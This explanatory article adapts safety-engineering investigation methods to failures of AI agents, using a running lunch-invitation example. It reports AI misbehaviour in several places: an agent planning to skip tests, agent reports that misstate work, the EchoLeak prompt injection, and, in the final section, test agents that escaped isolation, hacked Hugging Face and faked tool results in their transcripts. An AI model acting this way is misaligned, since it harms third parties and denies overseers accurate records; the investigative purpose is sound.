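# Event trees and causal-factor charts for failures of multi-step AI agents

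## What an agent run is, and the two kinds of chart

Events-and-causal-factors charts and event trees are diagrams from safety engineering that treat a failure as a sequence of smaller events. Accident investigators use the charts to work out how a particular accident happened, while risk analysts use the trees to work out what could follow from a particular fault. Both were developed in the United States in the 1970s, largely in work on nuclear energy.

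Failures of AI agents have that shape too. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. It may take hundreds of actions. If it ends by deleting the wrong files, the causes may include an action much earlier in the record and a permission that somebody granted months before.

### The anatomy of a run

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program, called the harness, which can carry out a fixed set of operations such as searching a directory, editing a file or sending an email. These operations are the agent's tools.

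A run, also called a "trajectory" in research papers, is one execution of the agent, from the task to the final outcome. It begins when the harness sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the task. The model writes a reply. If the reply includes a tool call, a request in a set format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, the harness carries out the operation. It then adds the call and the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model, which writes its next reply. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool, though a person or a spending limit may end it sooner.

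A step consists of one decision by the model, the tool call it makes, and the result that comes back. The history is the accumulated text, and the model bases each decision almost entirely on it. Step 3 can influence step 30 only if some trace of it is still in the history, or in a file or other system that the agent reads again.

Before carrying out a risky kind of call, some harnesses display an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse the action. The harness normally adds a refusal to the history like any other result, and the model continues from there.

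Suppose an office manager asks an agent to invite the design team to lunch on Thursday. The agent has tools for the calendar, the staff directory and email, and the harness requires approval before the agent sends any email.

1. The model calls the calendar tool, which returns an entry for lunch at 12:30 in a nearby café.
2. The model searches the directory for "design". The directory returns the names of two mailing lists, design-team and design-all.
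3. The model writes an invitation, addresses it to design-all and saves it as a draft.
4. The model calls the email tool to send the draft. The harness displays an approval prompt with the subject line and the message, the manager clicks "allow", and the mail server delivers the invitation.

The list design-team has 9 members. The list design-all has 410, in every office the company owns.

### Looking back at one accident

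According to *Root Cause Analysis Handbook* (Armstrong, Cecil and Taylor, 1989), a guide for investigators at the Savannah River nuclear site, Ludwig Benner and his colleagues developed the chart at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. Benner's premise was that an accident is a series of events during well-meant work that ends in unintended harm. The lunch invitation fits that premise exactly. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page fits it less well, because somebody intended the harm, but an investigator can still put those instructions on the chart.

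The textbook chapter *Event and Causal Factors Charts* is a little more cautious about the origin, saying the idea can "probably" be traced to Benner and others at the Board. It adds that in the early 1970s W. G. Johnson developed a broader approach to system safety, the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power. The chart became part of that approach. The Department of Energy's System Safety Development Center later taught the method, and in 1978 J. R. Buys and J. L. Clark wrote the center's manual, which Armstrong and colleagues reprint in full. DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024) still includes the method among four commonly used methods of investigation, and NERC's *Root-Cause Analysis Tools* (2024) recommends it to the companies that run the North American power grid.

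An example from the Savannah River handbook shows what the chart is for. An operator is told to close valve A and closes valve B. "Operator error" is an accurate description, but an investigator who stops there will probably recommend that operators be more alert, which prevents very little. An investigator who also asks whether the valve labels matched the written procedure may find something to fix. When an agent fails, it is similarly tempting to conclude that the model made a mistake and add a line to its instructions telling it to be careful.

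On the chart, an event is a single dated action by a named actor, and a condition is a state that held when an event occurred. A finished drawing shows the events from left to right with the conditions attached to them, but a table is enough for the lunch invitation.

| Time | Event | Conditions that bore on it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Agent read Thursday's calendar entry | Task gave the day but no time or place |
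| 10:02 | Agent searched the directory for "design" | Task named "the design team" but no mailing list |
| 10:03 | Agent addressed the draft to design-all | Directory had returned two similar names without the size of either list |
| 10:04 | Agent called the email tool | Harness required approval for outgoing email |
| 10:05 | Manager approved the call | Approval prompt displayed the subject and message but not the address; manager took the address to be right (presumptive) |
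| 10:05 | Mail server delivered the invitation to 410 people | Agent's account had permission to write to company-wide lists |

The last row holds the loss event, which did the damage and made the investigation necessary. The manager's belief about the address is presumptive, meaning that the investigator inferred it without direct evidence. An interview might confirm or refute it.

Several rows contain possible causal factors, which are events or conditions whose removal would have prevented or reduced the loss. These include the agent's choice of list, the approval prompt that left out the address, and the permission to write to 410 people. Armstrong and colleagues warn against fixing only the most visible factor, because incidents rarely have just one. Here, the agent's choice is the most visible factor and the one the company can least directly control.

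### Looking forward from one fault

The event tree has a longer prehistory, most of it discouraging. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons, proposed to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each one and combining the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company admitted within eight months that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both reactors and statistics.

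Meanwhile regulators relied on a different approach, in which designers listed the accidents they considered credible and built defences against each. In the early 1960s, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1983 manual *PRA Procedures Guide*, F. R. Farmer in Britain proposed judging a reactor by the reliability of the equipment that limits the consequences of a fault. The first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk began in 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission launched the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Commission's own Saul Levine. The same agency was therefore involved in the history of both diagrams. By the time the final report appeared in October 1975, the new NRC had taken over reactor regulation.

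An appendix to that report, NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), explains the method using the example of a broken coolant pipe. The break is the initiating event, the fault that starts the tree. Five safety functions should then operate: the reactor shuts down, emergency cooling reaches the core, other systems remove radioactivity and heat from the containment building, and the building stays intact. Each function either succeeds or fails, so the tree has 32 paths, each a possible accident. Analysts then remove the paths that make no physical sense and estimate a probability for each remaining branch.

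The appendix also explains the name. The technique is a modified form of the decision tree, which analysts had developed mainly for business problems. Reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so they involve few decisions, and "event tree" seemed the better term. With an AI agent, however, almost every fork on the tree is a choice by a model or a person.

For an agent, the initiating event is the first departure from normal work. In the lunch example, that is the draft addressed to the wrong list. The agent could still have kept the invitation from going to 410 people by correcting the address before sending, and the manager could have done so by refusing. Each of these chances is a branch point, where the sequence can go more than one way. The upper branch is the successful one, as in the reactor study.

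```
Draft addressed     Agent corrects     Manager refuses     Outcome
to design-all       the address?       the call?

                 ┌─ yes ────────────────────────────────── 9 people invited
─────────────────┤
                 │                  ┌─ yes ─────────────── nothing sent
                 └─ no ─────────────┤
                                    └─ no ──────────────── 410 people invited
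```

Only the bottom path took place. The causal-factor chart omits the other two paths because they didn't happen, and the event tree is drawn to show them. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of taking that branch given everything before it on the path. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the chance of its outcome. If the agent left a wrong address uncorrected in half of all such cases, and the manager then approved nine in ten of those calls (both figures are invented), 45 of every 100 drafts with a wrong address would reach the whole company.

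### What each diagram is good for

An investigator uses the chart to work out what happened and why, and the tree to work out what else could have happened and how often. A chart relies on the records of a single run, so gaps in those records weaken it. A tree needs figures from many runs, or somebody's judgement where there are no figures.

The Reactor Safety Study is a warning about that judgement. Bartel writes that a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had made reactor safety analysis more rational and had mapped many accident sequences well, but had understated the uncertainty of its numbers. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident the study had found more important than engineers had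 believed. Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the Lewis group, said some forty years after the study that it had missed no important sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He attributed its errors to a lack of data or experiments. This suggests that an event tree for an agent may be worth drawing for its paths alone, well before anyone has good numbers to put on it.

Analysts can also check the two diagrams against each other. Buys and Clark pointed out in the 1978 manual that a chart of an actual accident can help test engineers' earlier analysis of the system. Suppose the company had drawn a tree for its email agent before the lunch invitation went out. If none of the tree's paths matched the chart of the accident, the tree was incomplete.

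The word "event" can confuse an investigator who moves between the two kinds of chart. On a causal-factor chart, an event is something that happened, with a time and an actor, while the events on an event tree are possibilities, most of which never occur.

Both diagrams are harder to apply to agents, for two reasons. First, an agent's choices are random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it normally draws one fragment according to those probabilities. Given the same directory result a second time, the agent might well choose design-team. This is a problem for the causal-factor chart, because calling something a causal factor is a claim about what would have happened without it. If the directory had displayed the size of each list, the agent would probably have chosen the smaller one, but it may be impossible to be more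 certain than that. An event tree can include probabilities, but somebody still has to find out what they are.

Second, every decision depends on the whole history. Two runs may both arrive at a draft with the wrong address, one after a single search and the other after twenty steps in which the manager complained about delays. Both are at the same branch point on the tree, with the same probability, although the model reads a different text in each and may be much less likely to recheck the address in one of them. The 1975 NRC appendix states that the form of an event tree does not imply that failures are independent, and that analysts can handle dependent failures if they define the dependencies properly. Its examples are dependencies an engineer can find on a plan of the plant, such as three cooling systems that all draw water from one storage tank. The decisions in an agent's run share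 a history, which grows with every step, and there is no comparable plan showing how they depend on it.

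## Securing the records before they are lost

A run's history holds most of the evidence an investigator needs. It and the other records can soon be lost, because the agent may still be running and altering files, engineers want to repair the damage, and scheduled cleanup deletes old logs.

Stopping the harm comes first, but some ways of stopping it destroy less evidence than others. Some harnesses keep the agent's history only in memory, so suspending the agent's process is safer than closing it. Engineers should also copy a damaged disk before they restore it from a backup.

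### What to save first

The table lists eight kinds of record roughly in the order they disappear, though a particular harness or contract may change that order.

| Record | What destroys it | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| State of files and services | The agent's next action, or the first repair | What did the run change, and what was there before? |
| Exact context at each step | The session closes, or the harness replaces old history with a summary | What had the model read when it decided? |
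| Tool requests and raw results | Temporary machines shut down, or the harness keeps only a shortened result | What did the agent ask for, and what did the tool do? |
| Permissions | Somebody revokes the agent's credentials | Which actions were open to the agent, and which limit would have stopped it? |
| Approval records | The session closes, or the harness logs only the answer | Who allowed the action, and on what information? |
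| Provider-side logs | The provider's deletion schedule | Does the company's copy match what the model received and returned? |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The next update to the agent or a tool | What did the standing instructions allow or forbid? |
| Model and software versions | An automatic upgrade, and later the model's retirement | Which system failed, and can anyone still run it? |

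The exact context is the full text that the harness sent to the model at a given step. The conversation on the user's screen normally leaves out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions, and it may shorten the tool results, so it is a poor substitute. In a long run, the harness may also replace the early history with a summary to keep the text within the model's limit. An investigator working from the original conversation would then assume the model still had information that the summary left out.

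Repairs can erase evidence of what caused a failure. Suppose that, an hour after the lunch invitation, an administrator renames design-all to all-offices. The directory now contains two names that few people would confuse, and only the raw result of the agent's search shows the names the model had to choose between. Revoking a destructive agent's credentials is the right response, but it may also delete the list of what those credentials allowed, so somebody should export the list first.

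The model's provider may hold a copy of the inputs and outputs, though perhaps not for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that in May 2025 Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they ordinarily stored nothing. Those terms may have changed, so an investigator should check the current contract. The investigator should also ask the provider on the first day to preserve the run's logs, quoting any session or request identifiers that the harness recorded.

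### Which records bear on which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is mainly a framework for deciding what to look for. It borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the mistake behind an accident back to supervision and company practice. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, including its training data and human feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (also called the harness). Contextual factors are how the user defined the task on a particular occasion, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible course of action or carry it out. These errors are observable flaws in behaviour, and the framework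 does not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

In the lunch example, an approval prompt that leaves out the address is a system factor, and the two similar list names are a contextual factor. The agent's choice of design-all is a cognitive error. It could be a failure of understanding (the model took the name to mean the design team) or of decision-making (the model was unsure and didn't check).

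The framework then matches records to groups. System prompts, harness logs and change logs are relevant to system factors. User prompts, web pages and details of the tools are relevant to contextual factors. The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three groups. So are configuration settings and access to the system itself, which Ezell and colleagues want mainly for reconstructing an incident.

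The framework lists outside information as evidence of contextual factors only. This seems too narrow, because investigators need the web page itself to establish that a model misread it.

The EchoLeak vulnerability shows the limits of investigating a failure without its records. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the harness had failed to filter both the incoming email and the outgoing confidential data. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or had recognized that they were not and complied anyway, and these two failures might need different repairs. To investigate further, they wanted the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change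 logs for Microsoft's defences and its later patch.

Such records often contain personal data and trade secrets, so the framework recommends that an incident report include redacted logs, along with the exact model and system version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Developers and the companies deploying their agents would keep the complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation began. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the incident before the initial period ends.

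### Records for testing a suspected cause

Ezell and colleagues start with possible causes and list information that would help identify them. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) starts with the calculations an investigator would need to test whether one step changed the outcome, and derives from them what the record must contain. It specifies twelve requirements at four cumulative levels.

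| Level | What the record makes possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system in general | Technical documentation, and logs in whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstructing one run in order | Identifiers linking each step to the step whose output it used; the type of each step; its inputs and outputs; a fixed rule that determines the outcome |
| L2 | Rerunning a step with a different action while holding later randomness fixed | The source of each random draw; the probabilities behind it; model, software and hardware versions; which tools are safe to run again; the outside data each tool read, and when |
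| L3 | Defending the finding against a challenge | Logs that last as long as the documentation; a named holder for every part of the run; effects with their direction, and a count of cases where a derived figure was undefined |

At L1, the rule that determines the outcome must not call a model, because that model's randomness would mix with the effect under study. L1 also lets a company record a cryptographic hash in place of the content, provided it can still retrieve the content. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators can also hash every file as they copy it on the first day.

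At L2, somebody must classify each tool by its side effects, because rerunning step 4 of the lunch example with a live email tool would invite 410 people to lunch again. The record must also include the outside data that each tool read, because if the directory has changed, the rerun would use different data from the original run.

The requirement about randomness is the hardest to meet late. If a model's choices depend on a random number generator that advances with every call, changing one step can alter all the numbers after it. An investigator then can't tell whether a different outcome came from the change or from the different random numbers. Mahale's solution is to derive each number from a key made up only of the run, the step and the repetition, and to record the key. This takes no extra effort if a developer does it when designing the system, but it can't be added afterwards. Storing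 the probabilities behind each draw is expensive, and Mahale concedes that a company can skip it and accept wider error margins.

Nobody has tried the specification on a live system, and Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't control the random draws. It can still reach L1 and also record the versions, the safety of each tool and the outside data. It can then rerun a step many times and count the results, though no rerun will reproduce the original random draws.

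### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but this duty does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, but would not ordinarily include an assistant that writes code or sends invitations. For many agent failures, the only logging rules are therefore the company's own.

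The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to postpone the part that contains Article 12. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

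Even then, the logging duty will be of limited use to investigators. Article 12 sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mahale points out that the technical documentation must be kept for ten years, and that no one has to hold the whole record when a system is built from several companies' services. A European standard on logging may fill part of the gap. A draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but its contents are not public.

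According to Mahale, Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, required the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider might dispute that this applies yet, because the postponement also covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but the practice is worth adopting either way. The amending regulation also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents.

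### Reasoning written during the run

Many models write out some reasoning before they choose an action, but often little of it is available to an investigator looking for the motive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 developer sessions with coding agents. Only 670 contained any separately recorded reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the logs held summaries of what the models wrote.

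The full text of an agent's reasoning can be valuable where it survives. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its reasoning to cheat by skipping software tests. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out their stated decisions, and that the failures came earlier, when the agents drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The value of the reasoning may also depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful, meaning that it reflected the process behind the answer, when the model needed the reasoning to do the task.

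There is also good evidence that models leave influences on their answers out of their reasoning. In one kind of experiment, researchers put a hint into a question, select the cases where the hint affected the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it did in fewer than 20% of cases. If a stray sentence in a tool result influences an agent, the agent's reasoning may well not mention it.

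Some of the reasoning may also come after the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small models two sets of requests that could be answered with or without calling a tool. They trained a simple classifier to predict each choice from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets.

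To test whether this early signal influenced the choice, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity toward or away from calling a tool. The strongest shifts reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A shift taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without the shift, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With it, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user must want the volume control, then set the volume to 100, and nothing in the text showed that its activity had been altered.

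The experiment tested single decisions by models far smaller than those in most commercial agents, and the interference was artificial. In a multi-step run, the model often reads its reasoning from step 3 when it reaches step 4, so that reasoning can influence later actions even if it misdescribes the choice at step 3. The experiment still shows that written reasoning can't be assumed to describe accurately how a model made its choice.

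An investigator should therefore split a model's written reasoning into an event and a condition. Suppose the model in the lunch example wrote at 10:03 that design-all "looks like the full design team". The event is the model writing those words, which has direct evidence and a time. The condition is that this belief led the model to choose the list, and it should stay presumptive until other records or reruns support it. If the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is very weak evidence that the factor played no part.

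### Explanations given afterwards

After a failure, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. The "confession" that a coding agent wrote after destroying data at the company PocketOS is one such explanation. These explanations are weaker evidence than the reasoning the agent wrote at the time, because the model produces them after the loss and usually in reply to a question that implies fault.

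*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other answer, without access to information about how that process worked. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a situation closer to the one after an incident. Researchers asked six leading models to judge the age of a text's author, then revealed the truth and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The explanation blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model, DeepSeek V4, used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages the researchers read, it was criticising its own reasoning. The study concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of what produced the judgement. The task did not involve an agent, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's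 fluent admission of error as a finding about what caused it.

Agents also describe their work without being asked, in a report at the end of a task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the logs of tool calls. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, which is partly unavoidable because the median session has 59 actions and the median report makes four claims. More seriously, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

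Having another model check the reports is not safe either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims from the reports with those of a person reading the same logs. The model marked 66 of the claims as supported, and the person marked 36.

If an investigator wants to question the agent, it is better to save everything first and then question a copy without tools. The question and the answer both become part of the agent's history, and an agent with live tools may respond by trying to repair the damage. Asking several copies the same question is an easy check, because the answers are random too and may disagree.

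The chart records the agent's explanation as an answer it gave to a particular question after the loss event. The explanation should not count as evidence of a cause, though it can suggest where to look. If the lunch agent replied that it should have checked the size of the list, the investigator would have reason to check whether the directory could have displayed the size. The investigator would be no more certain whether the model had considered the size at 10:03.

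## Putting the records in time order

The records of a run usually come from several computers, whose clocks rarely agree exactly. An error of a few seconds matters only when two important events happen within a few seconds of each other. This is common with agents, because an agent can make several tool calls in the time a person takes to read one approval prompt.

### Correcting the clocks

The investigator should convert all times to one reference clock. The harness's clock is normally the best choice, since every tool call passes through the harness. The investigator should also put all times in one time zone, usually UTC, and keep the original timestamps in a separate column so that others can check the conversion.

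The offset is the amount by which another machine's clock differs from the reference clock. Any call that both machines recorded gives a range for it. Suppose the harness's clock reads s when it sends a request and r when it receives the reply, and the mail server stamps the request with time t. The server must have handled the request between s and r, so its clock is ahead of the harness's by at least t − r and at most t − s. If both are negative, the server's clock is behind. Quick calls give the narrowest ranges. With several calls, the offset must lie where their ranges overlap, unless the offset changed between calls. Computers adjust their own clocks, so it is worth measuring the offset both before and after the event.

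The investigator also needs to know which event each timestamp records. A tool call has up to four times: when the model proposed it, when a person approved it, when the harness sent it and when it took effect. A log may contain only one of these, and the gaps between them can be long. For example, a person may leave an approval request unanswered for an hour, or a mail server may hold a message in a queue.

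### A stop button that seemed to fail

Suppose the manager in the lunch example clicks "allow", then notices the address and clicks "stop". The invitation goes to 410 people anyway. The harness records when the model proposes a call and when the result comes back, but here the run ends before the email tool returns a result.

| Event | Clock | Recorded time | Time by the harness's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
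| Agent proposed saving the draft | Harness | 10:03:20.1 | 10:03:20.1 |
| Mail server saved the draft | Mail server | 10:03:25.6 | Between the rows above and below |
| Harness received the result | Harness | 10:03:20.9 | 10:03:20.9 |
| Agent proposed sending the email | Harness | 10:04:50.0 | 10:04:50.0 |
| Manager clicked "allow" | Harness | 10:05:10.6 | 10:05:10.6 |
| Mail server accepted the invitation | Mail server | 10:05:17.0 | 10:05:11.5 to 10:05:12.3 |
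| Manager clicked "stop" | Harness | 10:05:14.0 | 10:05:14.0 |

According to the recorded times, the mail server accepted the invitation three seconds after the manager clicked "stop". An investigator would probably conclude that the stop button was broken.

The saved draft shows that this is wrong. The server stamped it 10:03:25.6, but the harness sent the request no earlier than 10:03:20.1 and had the result by 10:03:20.9, so the server's clock was between 4.7 and 5.5 seconds fast. After correction, the server accepted the invitation about two seconds before the manager clicked "stop". The button may have worked correctly, and a better repair would be a short delay on outgoing email. If the manager had clicked at 10:05:12.0, the click would have fallen within the range of possible times for the invitation, and the timestamps would not have been enough to determine which came first.

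### Ordering without clocks

When timestamps don't settle the order of two events, we can sometimes infer it from dependence, because an event that used another event's output must have come after it. A server can't accept a message before somebody sends it, and an agent can't quote a file before the file's contents are in its history. If a timestamp contradicts such an order, the timestamp is wrong. Mahale recommends recording which earlier step's output each step used, and this is a good reason to do so.

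If two events lack usable timestamps and neither depends on the other, their order is unknown, and the timeline should show that. Software that merges logs will still put them in some order, which a reader may mistake for a finding.

A merged log also needs to name the actor in every entry. In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same sum and combined the logs into one table. Each row recorded the time, agent and tool for one tool call. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. A list of tool names alone would not have shown this.

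### One row for each actor

An events-and-causal-factors chart has no time scale. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* notes that investigators must therefore search dozens of boxes to find out what was happening at a given moment. Ludwig Benner, who helped develop the chart, also worked on Multilinear Events Sequencing, which has a time scale and gives each actor its own row. Kingsley Hendrick and Benner kept this arrangement in a later version, Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP).

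Each entry is an event, as on the other chart, and its wording should contain no judgemental adjectives or adverbs. "The agent carelessly emailed the whole company" becomes "agent called the email tool". An actor need not be a person, and the method's developers counted machines, tyres and even water. The stop-button example looks like this:

| Actor | 10:04:50.0 | 10:05:10.6 | No time recorded | 10:05:11.5 to 10:05:12.3 | 10:05:14.0 |
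|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | | Clicked "allow" | | | Clicked "stop" |
| Agent | Proposed the email call | | | | |
| Harness | | | Sent the call (presumptive) | | Ended the run |
| Mail server | | | | Accepted the invitation | |

The investigator then checks that the events in each row are in the right order, and that the events before each one were necessary and together sufficient for it to happen. The investigator added the harness's sending of the call to the table because of the second check. No log contains that event, but the server could not have accepted the invitation without it.

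The layout suits agents because several actors are often busy at once. An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the task. Suppose a sub-agent reads the calendar at 10:02:05, the manager moves lunch to 13:00 at 10:02:30, and the main agent writes "12:30" in the invitation at 10:03. In a single list, the main agent appears to ignore the manager's change. With a row for each actor and an arrow from the calendar reading to the invitation, readers can easily see that the main agent was using an old reading.

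This layout handles some cases awkwardly. If one agent makes several calls at once, its row needs splitting. The chart may need two time scales to show both a permission granted in March and a four-second deletion in July. It also has no symbol for "either of these". In the textbook chapter's example, a fire in July 1999 on the cargo ship *Nanticoke*, one of two hot parts of a generator had ignited leaking fuel and nobody could tell which, so the chart names the generator instead. Similarly, an investigator who knows that one of two sub-agents deleted a file, but not which one, can give the pair a single row.

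STEP also omits conditions, on the grounds that a condition changes only when an action changes it, so charting the action is enough. The lunch agent's permission to write to company-wide lists would appear as an administrator granting it. This works well for a timeline, but the events-and-causal-factors chart will need to include conditions.

### Gaps and shortened histories

An empty stretch in a row may mean that the actor did nothing or that nobody recorded what it did. Where a record is missing, the investigator should draw a bracket over the period and note the last entry before it, the first entry after it and the likely reason for the loss. If an event has no exact time, the investigator can draw a bar across the period in which it must have happened. On the *Nanticoke*, for example, the fuel began to escape between the chief engineer's inspection at 15:15 and an alarm shortly after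 16:00.

A complete log can still be misleading if the harness has compacted the early history into a summary. Suppose that at 9:40 the manager tells the agent never to write to company-wide lists. At 10:00 the harness compacts the history, and the summary omits the instruction. At 10:03 the agent chooses design-all. In the log, the agent appears to have disobeyed a clear instruction, but the text the model received at 10:03 did not include that instruction.

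Compaction belongs on the timeline as an event in the harness's row, with the summary attached. For each later decision, the investigator should work from the summary and whatever followed it. If the harness didn't save the summary, nobody can be sure what remained in the model's context, and any claim that it still had an instruction from before the compaction is presumptive.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

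In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many of them communicated through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

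Hugging Face had already built a timeline from its own side, reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had to use an open model on its own hardware to read the logs because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI lifted the restrictions on the model METR was using.

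The two companies connected their records through shared identifiers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that on 20 July its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

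METR received a copy of the folder that had served as the main message board, with about 1.2 million relevant entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. METR used text patterns to reassemble the files and to sort the remaining entries into types such as questions, results and coordination. This produced about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

METR also needed the transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only 3. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

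OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's folder name, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely author of 6 more. It discovered only with the larger set that agents had successfully faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts. The test was valuable because the messages and transcripts were separate records, so METR could use each to find gaps in the other.

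The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these by finding tool results that happened to show the real time, then spacing the actions evenly between them. This method treats an action that took an hour the same as one that took a second.

METR checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied exact times for ten actions that lay between known times, and METR's estimates for these were within a few minutes.

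That is accurate enough for ordering the main stages, but often not for deciding which of two agents acted first. METR credits one agent with the method of faking tool results that others copied. Three more agents seem to have faked results slightly earlier, though METR says its timestamps may be wrong. Matching each message with the agents that wrote and read it helps establish the order, because an agent can't read a message before another has written it. METR did this matching mainly to understand the messages.

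Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens (fragments of text), so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them all for twelve kinds of behaviour, and its staff read selected passages. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had lied. The counts of how many agents showed a given behaviour are therefore less reliable than the findings METR's staff checked by hand.

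The records were incomplete. Some agents communicated outside the board, though METR believes this was a small minority of the traffic. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. In three cases, METR traced a message to an agent whose transcript had ended between half an hour and three and a half hours earlier, so the end of a transcript did not reliably show that the agent had stopped.

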